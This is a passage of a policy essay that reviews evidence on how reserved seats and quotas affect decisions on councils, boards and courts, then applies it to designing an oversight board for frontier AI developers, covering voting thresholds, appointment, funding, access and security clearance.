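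When a second woman joined a council that would otherwise have had one, the first woman made nearly one more motion per meeting, and her share of all motions rose by 14.8 percentage points. But the council did not clearly change how much it spent or what it spent the money on. Councils were also no more likely to reject motions or split over them.

Brito Rebolledo and colleagues think this is because the men and women on these councils mostly wanted similar things, since their motions covered much the same topics. Topics are a crude measure of what councillors want, because two councillors can both propose motions about parks and still disagree about the budget. But such disagreements would probably have led to more split votes.

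This explanation also fits India's women chiefs, who shared other women's priorities, and American women judges, who differed from men on sex discrimination and changed panels' decisions in those cases. It does not fit Germany's worker directors, who presumably want to raise workers' pay more than shareholders do but had no detectable effect on it.

### Whether their votes can decide the outcome

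Voting power does not fully explain why some reserved seats change decisions and others do not. It may explain the German result, since workers with a third of the seats cannot win a vote alone, and neither can a lone community member on an ethics board. But two male judges who could outvote the woman on their panel often moved towards her position instead. Patients can outvote everyone else on a health centre's board, yet the size of their majority made little difference to the care the centre provided.

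The voting rule may matter as much as the number of votes, because it affects who speaks and what they speak about. Karpowitz and colleagues tested this by varying both the rule and the number of women in their five-person groups. Members discussed how to share the money they would earn from a task, without knowing what the task would be. After about 25 minutes on average, they voted by secret ballot on whether to let everyone keep what they earned, share everything equally or guarantee a minimum income.

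The table shows how much of the talking the average woman and man did in mixed groups. An equal share would be 20%.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

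Under majority rule, women reached an equal share of speaking time only when they held four of the five places. Under unanimity, members of whichever sex was outnumbered spoke more, including a lone woman or a lone man. Adding women therefore did not raise each woman's share under that rule.

Afterwards, members voted for the most influential person in their group. Under majority rule, a woman came first (or tied) in 13% of groups with one or two women and 73% of groups with three or four. No woman came first under this rule when she was the only woman in her group. Under unanimity, a woman came first (or tied) in 25% of groups with one or two women and 53% of groups with three or four.

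Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, used the same groups to study what members discussed and decided. They counted words about children, families, the poor and the needy, subjects that women in national surveys tend to stress more than men do. Under majority rule, women's use of these words more than tripled as the number of women rose from one to five, but under unanimity it did not rise. When women were outnumbered, a woman was the first to raise one of these subjects in 6% of majority-rule groups and 31% of unanimity-rule groups. Under majority rule, the share of men who mentioned children also rose, from 19% in groups with one woman to 62% in groups with four.

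Under majority rule, mixed groups with mostly women also set the guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups with mostly men. For comparison, all-female groups set it well above $30,000 on average. Under unanimity, the difference between mostly female and mostly male groups was not statistically significant.

The researchers think unanimity helped outnumbered women because four men can ignore a lone woman under majority rule but need her vote under unanimity. Members then expect to hear from everyone. Hard bargaining is a less likely explanation, because the researchers did not tell the groups what would happen if they failed to agree.

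The evidence on speaking is stronger than the evidence on decisions. Each combination of decision rule and membership had only six to ten groups, and the tests counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes a significant result easier to get. Finding a significant difference under majority rule but not under unanimity also does not prove that the rule was responsible. The participants were all white, non-Hispanic people who met for a single session, whereas a board may work together for years.

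Later experiments support parts of the result. *Who Does the Talking Here?* found that men did far more of the talking in mixed-gender online teams of four. *The Impact of Gender Composition in Teams on Women's Desire to Lead*, a 2023 Swedish research brief from SNS, reports that women in mostly male teams influenced the team's decision less and were swayed more by others. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Substantive Representation?*, an experiment presented in April 2026, found that women's presence led to substantive representation.

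### Whether they hold the chair

Several cases suggest that the chair affects decisions more than an ordinary seat does. Women chiefs changed spending in India, and the harm to women candidates in France appeared almost entirely in committees with male presidents. On health centre boards, patients seemed to have an effect only through the executive committee.

*Strength in Numbers?* (Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the effect of a leader's gender. The researchers put 868 American students into mixed six-person groups that met weekly for four months, and halfway through they randomly chose a man or a woman to lead each group. Before then, outnumbered women received fewer votes for most influential member than their share of the group would predict. Afterwards, the votes women received came close to parity in groups led by women but not in groups led by men. Survey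 measures of sexist attitudes did not change, so the leader seems to have affected how members behaved without changing their beliefs. The votes measured who the students thought was influential, and a group could give a woman more credit without making different decisions.

Holding the top post is not enough by itself to change decisions. Scheduled Caste chiefs in India held the same post as women chiefs but had no clear effect on who received benefits. Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko compared American cities after close elections for mayor and found that the winner's sex had little effect on the size of local government or how it spent money. Perhaps male and female mayors, like councillors, wanted similar things.

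### Who picks them, and what help they have

Bodies that help choose their own reserved members, as ethics boards and FINRA do, may pick people who already agree with them. But independent selection does not reliably change decisions. German workers elect their own directors, and pay did not rise. Independent selection may not be necessary either, since layoffs apparently fell in Norway even though shareholders chose the new women directors.

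Information seems to matter more than votes. Finnish worker representatives mostly had no vote, but seeing the company's accounts may have helped them protect jobs. On American pension boards, inexperience explained most of the lower returns associated with elected plan members. Patients on health centre boards hold a majority of the votes but depend on managers for information, which may be why they have little influence.

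There is less evidence on staff and pay. ICANN's registries have paid staff, while many non-commercial members are volunteers. But registries also have more formal power, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of staff. Israeli directors attended more meetings when they could collect two fees in a day, so pay can affect attendance, but this doesn't show that it affects decisions. Researchers could test whether staff support changes decisions by randomly giving some reserved members a paid assistant.

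### Whether the body's decisions bind

A binding decision takes effect unless someone has the legal power to overturn it, while advice takes effect only if someone else accepts it. If a quota changes an advisory assembly's recommendations on 30 of 100 questions and the government follows a third of the assembly's advice, about ten outcomes change. A quota that changed ten of a binding board's decisions would have the same effect. In practice, the assembly's figure would probably be lower, because governments tend to follow advice they already agreed with.

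Most bodies in the table make binding decisions, including those where reserved seats had no clear effect, so binding power is not enough to make reserved seats change decisions. It may not be necessary either, since Ireland's assembly on abortion could only make recommendations but probably influenced the scope of the law that followed.

Organisations may be more willing to give outsiders many seats when they can ignore the result. Citizens hold every seat in assemblies that governments can overrule, while American ethics boards, which can stop a study, often have only one community member. This pattern makes it hard to separate the effect of binding power from the effect of the number of seats. Health centres are an exception because patients there have both a majority and binding power, but patient control seems to have changed little.

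The scope of a decision also matters. Meta was free to reject its Oversight Board's advice on the word "shaheed", but it accepted most of it, and this affected far more posts than a typical binding ruling does.

### The idea of a critical mass

Many supporters of quotas believe that a minority gains influence only when it reaches a critical mass, usually put at 30%. The idea draws on the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter's 1977 study of a large American corporation. *From a Small to a Large Minority Women in Scandinavian Politics* (Dahlerup, 1988) applied Kanter's work to politics.

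In Kanter's account, members of a minority that makes up no more than about 15% of a group are "tokens". Others treat them as symbols of their kind, and they struggle to form alliances. Between about 15% and 40%, minority members can form alliances and begin to influence the group's culture. In a more balanced group, how well people do depends more on factors other than their share of the group. Kanter described a gradual change and did not use the term "critical mass".

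Many people trace the 30% figure to Dahlerup, who in fact found no specific turning point in Nordic politics and proposed studying "critical acts" instead, such as the adoption of a quota. Childs and Krook (2008), in *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation*, found that later scholars had often misread both Kanter and Dahlerup. The number spread anyway. In 1990 a United Nations council endorsed a target of 30% women in decision-making positions, and 30% became the most common quota for election candidates, according to Grey, Tremblay and Dahlerup (2006), in *Do Women Represent Women?*

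Some evidence suggests a threshold. In *Point break*, Funk, Paul and Philips used machine learning to relate women's share of legislative seats to government spending. Their data covered nearly 150 countries, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Women politicians drive spending on education and healthcare* (2021). Education spending rose only once women held about 20% of seats, and it levelled off above 40%. But countries that elect more women also differ in other ways that affect spending. The method also splits data at cutoffs, which can make a gradual rise look like a step.

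American city councils provide better evidence of cause. Adding a second woman to a council made the first more active, but adding another after that did not make the women already there more active. On a typical council of six, the change therefore happens somewhere between 17% and 33% women, which is consistent with the 30% rule. However, council spending did not change when the second woman joined.

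Other evidence points to different thresholds or to none. In the five-person groups under majority rule, women spoke as much as men only when they held 80% of the places. Under unanimity, the difference between men and women was not statistically significant when women held 20% or 40% of the places, but men spoke significantly more when women held 60% or 80%. In New Zealand's parliament, debate on childcare and parental leave increased after women passed 15% of seats in 1984. But when women held about 30%, politicians expressed more hostility to feminism, and women later claimed less often to speak for women. *Does a Critical Mass Exist?* examined legislatures from 1949 to 1997 and found that reaching a critical mass did little or nothing to speed up women's later gains in seats. Childs and Krook (2009) reject both a precise tipping point and a steady relationship between numbers and outcomes.

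Brito Rebolledo and colleagues offer a model that could explain why the threshold varies. A woman speaks if the benefit exceeds a personal burden that shrinks as more women join. Suppose the benefit of a motion to her is 5, and the burden of proposing it is 6 when she is the only woman but 4 when there are two. She starts proposing motions when the second woman arrives, and a third makes no difference. If the benefit were 7, she would have proposed the motion even as the only woman. In the model, policy changes only if women also want something sufficiently different from what men want.

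### Cases that no explanation fits

Adding women to hiring committees made the male members harsher on women candidates in Italy and Spain but more favourable to them in Brazil. These results are the hardest to account for, because none of the explanations above predicts opposite reactions to the same kind of change.

The results of quotas for India's village chiefs are also puzzling. Permanent quotas in tribal areas moved jobs from one group to another, which would be surprising if caste quotas achieved less than women's quotas because redistributing jobs is harder than building wells.

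It is also odd that about two women on a typical Norwegian board apparently prevented many layoffs, while German workers with a third of the seats did not raise pay. Boards may find it easier to spare jobs than to raise wages, which would also fit the Finnish results. But that would not explain why the estimated effect in Norway was so large.

### Small samples and dramatic results

Some of the conflicting findings may be due to chance. Suppose a reserved seat raises a board's approval rate from 50% to 60%, and researchers compare 100 decisions made with the seat and 100 made without it. About seven in ten such studies would miss this effect, finding no statistically significant difference.

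The other three would exaggerate the effect. With samples of this size, a difference must be at least about 14 points to be significant, and the significant results would average about 18 points. Journals are more likely to publish significant and surprising findings, so readers could see several studies reporting an effect nearly twice its true size and few reporting none.

A null result is hard to interpret without its margin of error. The German study is precise enough to rule out a large effect on pay, but the study of caste quotas cannot rule out a sizeable gain in benefits. Large estimates from small samples, such as the employment gain in Norway, deserve similar caution.

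## How to design an oversight board for a frontier AI developer

Nobody has measured how reserved seats affect bodies that oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Designers of such bodies have to rely on evidence from company boards, village councils and courts. Most of their plans are for one industry-wide body, but a board for a single developer would raise the same questions about seats, votes and access to information.

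### The plans of 2026

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants an industry-funded standards body, supervised by the US government and similar to FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

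Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a proposed board with a majority of independent members. Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sitting beside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. His list includes no representatives of workers, users or the general public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that would have the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

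Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

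Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a standards body without government oversight. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, before deciding who could be a member.

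Congress has a different plan in front of it. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, relies on auditors instead of a board. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two main levels of scrutiny:

| Developer's revenue and AI spending over three years | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it follows it |
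| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to secure independence and would, for example, bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

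### Rival views on the seats

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for a board. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of getting a seat each, which would make it harder for one company to push rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Thomas emphasizes the board because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervised AI would follow the party in power. The president could not dismiss the board of a private nonprofit.

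In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy have less faith in boards. They want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, but argue that board composition alone has never secured independence. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They therefore want neutral money to pay for writing the standards, industry money to pay only for shared testing tools, and outside institutions to carry out the tests.

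FINRA's recent history supports their doubts, since it asked in November to end the public majority that Thomas recommends copying. But Nguyen and colleagues defend their own reserved seats mainly as a source of trust. They expect allies and the public to disregard a certificate from a body that has no seats for those groups. They could be right even if the reserved members never changed a decision.

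Others object to the whole model. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Adding public members would only partly address this complaint, because a smaller rival also wants its own say. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about the government and argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

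An essay on the legal website Just Security argues against trusting either governments or companies, and proposes several layers of oversight, including independent boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. Meta's Oversight Board wants to provide one of those layers. It has tested ten AI models for limits on free expression, but no company besides Meta has publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

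### Which decisions the board controls

A board that votes only on public releases may act too late, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months beforehand. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests before internal use too, and Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators to have access to unreleased systems. A board could also control changes to the developer's safety framework. A vote on what counts as a dangerous test result affects every later model, so a reserved seat may matter more in that vote than in a vote on any single release.

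The rules also have to settle what happens when the board fails to decide. Suppose the developer chooses four of a board's nine members, and the other five all oppose a release. If everyone attends, the five can block the release whether the rules require five votes to approve it or five votes to stop it. If one of the five is ill or their seat is empty, the developer's four members still can't approve the release, but the four remaining opponents can't stop it either. The release is then blocked under the first rule but goes ahead under the second, so the second rule lets the developer benefit from absences and empty seats.

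### Whom the seats stand for

A frontier model can affect almost anyone, and a board of nine can't include every affected group, so no group has an obvious claim to the reserved seats. Translators may lose work to the model, hospitals may face hackers who use it, and people in countries with no AI industry would suffer in a pandemic that it helped someone start.

The best choice of members for reserved seats depends on what the board decides. In the cases where reserved members changed decisions, they usually wanted something different from their colleagues or knew something useful. A translators' union has strong views about jobs, but if the board only judges whether a model would help hackers, the union's representative may have nothing to add that others wouldn't. The head of security at a hospital network would know how long hospitals take to fix a newly discovered flaw, and would have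 to deal with the attacks if a release came too soon.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding a privacy campaigner to a board that only reviews weapons tests would not solve this, because the board would also need authority over privacy.

Choosing members by lot avoids having to pick a group, but two people are a small sample. If 30% of the public holds a certain view, there is a 49% chance that neither of two randomly chosen members holds it. A citizens' assembly of 100 would almost certainly include people who do. The assembly could settle general questions, such as how much risk would justify delaying a useful medical model, and the public members could apply its answers to particular releases. This would give those members a clear position to defend, which community members on research ethics boards often lack.

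Seats for allied governments would add members with their own staff and expertise. There is some demand for this. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. But a Japanese or Dutch official would represent their government, which may want a strong domestic AI industry more than its citizens do.

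### Nine seats and four voting rules

Suppose the developer's four members on the nine-seat board all want to release a new model, and the other five are three independent experts and two public members. If release needs five votes, the developer's members need only one more, and the public members can't block it without all three experts. If release needs seven votes, the two public members and one expert can block it.

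The table adds a rough estimate of how much the public seats matter when the model is risky. The estimate assumes each expert has a 60% chance of voting for release, each public member has a 40% chance, and all members vote independently. The last column shows the result if two more experts held the public seats.

| Votes needed for release | Extra votes the developer's four need | Experts the public members need to block release | Chance of release | Chance with five experts and no public members |
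|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 91% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 54% | 68% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 21% | 34% |

The same two public members reduce the chance of release by about one percentage point under the five-vote rule and by 14 points under the seven-vote rule. These figures are rough, and the public members' influence could be greater if they persuade the experts during discussion, or smaller if they defer to them.

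A stricter rule also blocks more safe models. If each expert had a 95% chance of approving a safe model and each public member a 90% chance, the board would block about 0.3% of safe models under the seven-vote rule and 4% under the eight-vote rule. Seven looks like a reasonable compromise on these assumptions, though someone who feared a dangerous release far more than a delay might choose eight.

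The board should be able to adopt new safety requirements by a simple majority rather than seven votes. Under the seven-vote rule, the developer's four members could block every new requirement, much as the companies that hold ICANN contracts can block new rules for themselves. With a simple majority, the other five members could adopt a requirement if they all agreed.

On an industry-wide board, Thomas's choice between a lead of two and a lead of three matters because it changes how many independent governors the industry needs to block a new rule. With seven independent governors and five from industry, the industry needs only one, since a six–six tie defeats the rule. With eight independent governors and five from industry, it needs two.

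### Who nominates, removes and pays

Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would then need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the winner.

Thomas thinks this would produce independent governors whom the industry respects. It would also let three of the five industry governors keep out anyone they disliked, which would probably exclude the industry's most effective critics. The industry could also gain by refusing every candidate, because on a board with eight independent governors and five from industry, the independents would lose their majority once three of their seats were empty. A rule that members stay until they are replaced would remove that incentive.

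Public seats need an appointment process that the developer can't block. Thomas suggests that a committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics might choose the first independent governors, because there would be no sitting governors to approve them. The same kind of committee could keep filling the public seats, and the industry could object only to a conflict of interest.

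Thomas would let only the board remove its members and would give them staggered terms of more than four years. But if the nine-seat board could remove a member by simple majority, the developer's four members and one ally could dismiss a public member before an important vote. Requiring seven votes and proof of misconduct would prevent this.

A developer can also weaken a board by cutting its budget, as Meta has reportedly begun to do with its Oversight Board. Thomas proposes funding an industry-wide body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law, so that no single developer supplies much of the money. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit funding for several years and tie it to model access, so that they can't quietly withdraw the money or the access. A board for a single developer could ask for several years' funding in advance.

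### Access, staff and security clearance

According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now decide what outside evaluators see, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would still work if someone tried to deceive the auditors. A board could refuse to vote until an audit reached a set level.

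Members also need help understanding the information they receive. Without it, they may have to rely on the developer's managers, as patients on health centre boards seem to rely on their centres' managers. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so two engineers working only for the public members would cost about $2 million a year. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so this would be less than 0.1% of its annual AI spending.

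Thomas also proposes a committee of the developers' safety officers, who could take their concerns directly to the board. Public members would then hear about a problem from the people who found it, even if managers wanted to play it down.

If the board covers only public members' expenses, most of them will be retired, wealthy, or employed by an organization with an interest in the board's decisions. Public members should receive the same pay as other members, at a rate fixed before their term begins.

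Security clearance is harder to arrange. Members may need it to see test results that could help an attacker, and Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the clearance that sensitive cyber and biological testing requires. That conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to give allied governments seats. But they also suggest sorting findings into unclassified ratings, results confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. An allied official could then vote on general rules and see the ratings but not the classified details.

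The same arrangement would make public members powerless if none of them had clearance, because the others would settle the hardest cases without them. The board could begin clearance checks as soon as it had a nominee, and require a cleared public member to be present for any classified vote. The drawback is that a government could keep out members it dislikes by refusing them clearance.

### Expertise, speed, secrecy and tokenism

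Thomas argues that a retired teacher could serve as a governor without being able to tell whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, because staff would draft the rules and run the tests. Governors would need good judgement and a willingness to challenge people, more like an activist investor than an eminent academic.

Some of the questions that remain after testing are not technical. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would speed up cancer research but slightly increase the chance of a deadly attack. Scientists can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority on how to weigh one against the other. Inexperience is still a concern, because it seems to have cost pension funds money when plan members sat on their boards. Public members need training and staff, and they should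 sit beside experts instead of replacing them.

A board could also delay a release that would help people. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them, so each week of delay may leave some systems exposed. But Hassabis's plan allows up to 30 days for testing, and a board that saw results as they arrived could vote soon after the last one. Informal oversight is not always faster. In June 2026 the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios.

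In an emergency, the board should be able to stop a model faster than it can approve one. For example, any three of the nine members could be allowed to pause a model for a week while the full board prepared to vote. Under the seven-vote rule, those three could block a release anyway, so the pause would mainly add the power to halt a model already in use.

The third worry is that a board would either leak secrets or use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In September a coalition protested against a confidential federal framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret, but argues that the government must publish the framework's standards, structure and operation. Secrecy also puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. A board could likewise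 publish its rules, votes and reasons while withholding instructions that would help an attacker. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* adds that published decisions create precedents and let outsiders criticise them. The board could temporarily withhold the names of members who face threats, as Meta's Oversight Board does for its panellists.

The most serious objection is tokenism. Two public members may make a decision look respectable without affecting it, and survey experiments have found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily from a panel that looks representative. The objection would be largely correct under the five-vote rule in the example. Public members have real influence if they can block a release with one ally, have their own staff and can publish a dissent. A developer that refused all three would probably do less harm by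 leaving out the public seats, because nobody would then think its board represented the public.

### How to learn whether the seats matter

An industry-wide body could test whether its public members change its decisions by randomly assigning each case to a panel with or without them. Each panel would have nine people drawn at random from a larger pool. If panels without public members blocked 10% of releases and panels with them blocked 20%, the body would need about 200 decisions from each type of panel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Frontier developers release too few models for that, so the experiment should also include smaller decisions, such as which extra tests to demand or whether an incident report is complete.

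Sending each file to two panels, one with public members and one without, would require fewer cases. Suppose the panels reviewed 100 files and disagreed on 20, and the panel with public members was stricter in 15 of those. If the seats made no difference, there would be only about a 4% chance of a split at least that uneven. After both panels had decided, the body could choose by lot which decision would count, so that both had reason to take every case seriously.

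A single developer's board can't randomise its permanent members, but it can record how each member would vote before the discussion and how they vote after it. If the public members start out opposed and two experts have joined them by the end, the public members probably persuaded someone, which the final count alone wouldn't show. The board should also keep the developer's first submission, because comparing it with the last would show some of the safeguards the developer added before the vote.

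Published dissents can help test whether the public members improve decisions or only change them. A dissent might predict that criminals will use a model to hack small hospitals within six months of its release, and researchers could later check that prediction against incident reports. After enough cases, they could compare the dissenters' record with the majority's. The voluntary period that Hassabis proposes would be a good time to begin, because a failed review could not yet keep a model off the market and developers would have less to lose from an experiment.
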